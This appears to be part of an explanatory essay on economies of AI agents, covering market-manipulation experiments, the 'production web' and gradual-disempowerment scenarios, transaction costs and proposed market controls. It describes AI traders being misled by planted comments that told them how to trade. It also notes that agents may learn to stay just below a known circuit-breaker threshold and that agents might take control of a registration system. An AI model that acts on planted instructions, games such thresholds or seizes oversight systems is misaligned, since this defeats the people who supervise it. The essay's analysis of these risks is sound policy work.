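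Those programs followed much simpler rules than today's agents do. To study language models, Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one asset whose true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. They gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random with copies of one AI model. The more AI traders there were, the more closely the price followed the true value. With only AI traders, the average gap between the price and the true value was $1.33 to $2.10, depending on the model.

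The researchers then showed every agent eight comments per round claiming that the available estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. This reversed the benefit, and in markets with only AI traders the average gap was five to seven times as large as with random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent when the comments were neutral.

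The result shows that agents can turn a false report into a market-wide error, but it probably exaggerates the danger. The comments included instructions to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured how well the agents follow instructions. Every agent also saw the same comments, and none contradicted them. Real traders have different sources, and some would profit by betting against the crowd.

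Regulators have paid more attention to similarity than to speed. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules between countries, named correlated responses and dependence on outside suppliers as channels of risk. Ross and colleagues also cite a December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board when discussing the danger that similar models make institutions behave alike and become harder to supervise.

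Existing controls assume slower changes. American bank regulators' guidance has firms validate a model before use and review it periodically. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025), in *The Agentic Regulator*, consider this inadequate for agents that adapt as they trade. They propose software beside each model that can intervene within milliseconds, with further checks by the firm, the regulator and independent auditors. The regulator's agents would look for dangerous patterns across many firms. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that tools for protecting the whole financial system target human failures, not unexpected interactions between agents. It overstates the contrast when it says that people's correlated behaviour is always intentional, since depositors in a bank run don't plan to act together. But a bank run usually leaves officials hours or days to respond.

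### Why a firm might stop checking its agent

In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a scenario he called the "production web". Companies first buy software that advises their managers, then let the software replace those managers, up to and including the chief executive. Companies that are slow to automate go out of business. The survivors trade more and more with one another, each in effect maximising output in its own industry, and become too fast and complex for people to judge whether they do any good. Eventually they use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water. All this happens without any agent rebelling or any company intending the outcome.

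Whether competition removes human oversight depends on who benefits from it. Suppose a shop makes $40,000 a year and considers paying someone $50,000 a year to review its agent's decisions. If the reviewer prevents $60,000 of the shop's own losses, hiring her raises its profit to $50,000 and gives it an advantage over rivals without a reviewer. But if she prevents $20,000 of the shop's losses and $100,000 of harm to other people, hiring her cuts its profit to $10,000, and a rival without a reviewer can charge less. Competition therefore removes oversight that mainly protects outsiders, unless the law makes the shop pay for the harm and the shop can afford to.

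The real shops that agents have run show little of this pressure. Luna's computing at Andon Market cost about as much as a human manager, and the shop still lost money. The pressure is more plausible in work such as software or trading, where agents perform better and speed matters more.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from companies to the whole of society. It has six premises:

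1. The economy, culture and governments mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because all three need human work and thought.
3. If AI does that work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
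5. A loss of influence in one system spreads to the others, for example when rich companies lobby for weaker laws.
6. If all three drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect what happens, and might not even be able to meet their basic needs.

The third premise matters most. Employees can refuse to carry out a harmful order, and a government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has to keep some of them on its side. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil revenue, which depends less on its citizens' consent. They also describe a milder outcome, in which people could stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy, and a worse one, in which they could not afford land, energy or food.

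Companies run by agents still have owners, who can replace an agent that works against them. However, Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems will do too much, too fast, for close supervision, and that owners who insist on it will lose to competitors who don't. Their argument is weaker for simple powers such as stopping payments, which owners can keep with little competitive disadvantage. Even an owner in full control may want only profit, so control by owners does not protect everyone else.

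Companies also need customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the American economy, which ought to force companies to make what people want. But most people can spend because they earn wages. Wages and other payments for labour are about 60 per cent of national income, and if they fall towards zero, so does most people's influence as customers. Companies would then compete to serve whoever still received the profits. Production would lose all connection with human wants only if companies kept reinvesting their profits for their own sake.

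In a 2023 model by the economists Ely and Szentes, which Hadfield and Koh summarise, machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Some machines copy themselves unusually fast, and buyers can't reliably tell them from the rest. In every stable outcome, the fast copiers take over and human consumption falls to zero. This extreme result depends on buyers being unable to identify the fast copiers, which gives governments a reason to keep track of agents.

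Governments could also tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would make citizens depend on the state just as the state stops depending on them. Norway has lived partly on oil for decades and remains a democracy, which counts against any simple version of this claim. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and its government still needs its citizens' work. Laws could also require human oversight, but companies that gain from automation will lobby against them, and governments may fear losing business to neighbouring countries.

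*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted AI progress. Slower progress would give people more time to respond but would not change the incentives. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect a drift but do not measure one, and they concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

### What cheaper transactions could bring

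The case for an economy of agents builds on Ronald Coase's 1937 argument that companies exist because using a market costs money. Buyers have to find sellers, bargain and enforce agreements, so a company does a job itself when that is cheaper. A grocer who needs an hour to get one quote may stay with a poor supplier for years, while an agent could ask 50 suppliers in a minute. In a 2025 paper called *The Coasean Singularity?*, the economist Peyman Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents could sharply reduce these costs, though they also expect congestion and new ways to hide prices.

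AI agents could make companies smaller or larger. If buying from others gets cheaper, companies can do less themselves. But agents could also make large companies easier to run, because they share information almost instantly and developers can train them not to shirk. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which falling internal costs cause a sudden shift from many specialised companies to a few that operate in many industries. It is unknown which effect will be stronger, but having only a few large companies would make shared failures worse.

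Customers could gain directly from having their own agents. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) expect agents to compare prices, challenge unfair charges and give ordinary people the sort of help that only the wealthy can now afford. They say online platforms are preventing this by blocking agents, and they want a presumption that people may send an agent wherever they may go themselves. Amazon has won a preliminary injunction against the AI company Perplexity over such access.

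An agent that can search everywhere may still choose badly. Hadfield and Koh describe a model of matchmaking by Annie Liang in which AI copies of people search an unlimited pool on their behalf. When compatibility depends on many traits, small errors in the copies add up, and a person does better by meeting just two candidates face to face. In a large market, shopping agents' mistakes cancel out if they are independent and average zero, but if most agents favour the same website, prices stop reflecting what people want.

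In the first experiments on Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market Microsoft released in 2025, agents for 100 customers searched for services and negotiated with agents for 300 businesses. The best models came close to the ideal result when the search worked perfectly, but did much worse as the market grew. All of them strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better product. If real agents shopped this way, businesses would have a reason to invest in speed instead of quality, and would lose sales if they had a human check offers before sending them.

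### Rules for a market of agents

Hadfield and Koh argue that markets work only because of institutions that people take for granted. For example, a company has to register before it can sue or be sued, and a lender can look up a borrower's history. Agents have no equivalent registration or records. One remedy is to register each agent to a responsible person or company, much as Hoel and Aguirre propose. Hadfield and Koh expect this to require new liability rules, because people are usually liable only for harm that was foreseeable. They also suggest licences for agents that work in fields such as law or finance.

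Records of past conduct would help honest agents find partners, but cooperation may break down if agents can falsify them. If the records are permanent, buyers may also choose the few agents with long histories over better newcomers.

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, propose a more complete design. They worry that many limited agents could together become as capable as a single very powerful AI system without anyone noticing. In their plan, agents trade in a market with controlled links to the outside world, and no agent may enter without an unforgeable ID tied to its legal owner. The same applies to agents that other agents create. The market also has three financial and automatic controls:

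- **Deposits.** An agent pays a deposit before a risky job and loses it for misconduct. To deter the $105 lie about soda prices, which one supplier in ten would detect, the total penalty would have to exceed $1,050.
- **Small taxes on each interaction.** A tax of one cent would cost a shop that sends 50 messages 50 cents, but an agent that sends a million would owe $10,000.
- **Circuit breakers.** If activity rises suddenly, the system first slows down or charges the agents involved, and in an emergency it pauses everything except essential work.

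Circuit breakers have the best record, since a five-second pause in trading helped during the 2010 flash crash. But an exchange can pause trading because all its trades pass through one system, whereas the two booksellers' programs interacted just by reading each other's prices. Pausing a food supplier could also do more harm than pausing share trading. Tomašev and colleagues suggest keeping some triggers secret, because agents may learn to stay just below a known threshold.

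Registration is most useful for identifying who is responsible. It would do little about shared failures, because 100 registered shops can still run on one faulty model. A register that also listed each business's underlying model would let insurers and regulators count how many businesses a single fault could affect. Ross and colleagues also want regulators to measure how similarly different models behave, since their results suggest that using models from different developers is not enough. Giving agents different sources of information might help more, because a false report would then mislead fewer of them at once.

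The design is also subject to the competitive pressure it is meant to contain. Safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so businesses may prefer to trade outside the controlled market. Tomašev and colleagues hope that customers will pay more for certified agents, which is plausible when the customer bears the risk but less so when a stranger does. Making the market compulsory would solve that problem, but whoever ran the register could then shut a business out of the economy by cancelling its agent's ID. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that a powerful company or the agents themselves might take control of such a system, and they leave open how to prevent it.
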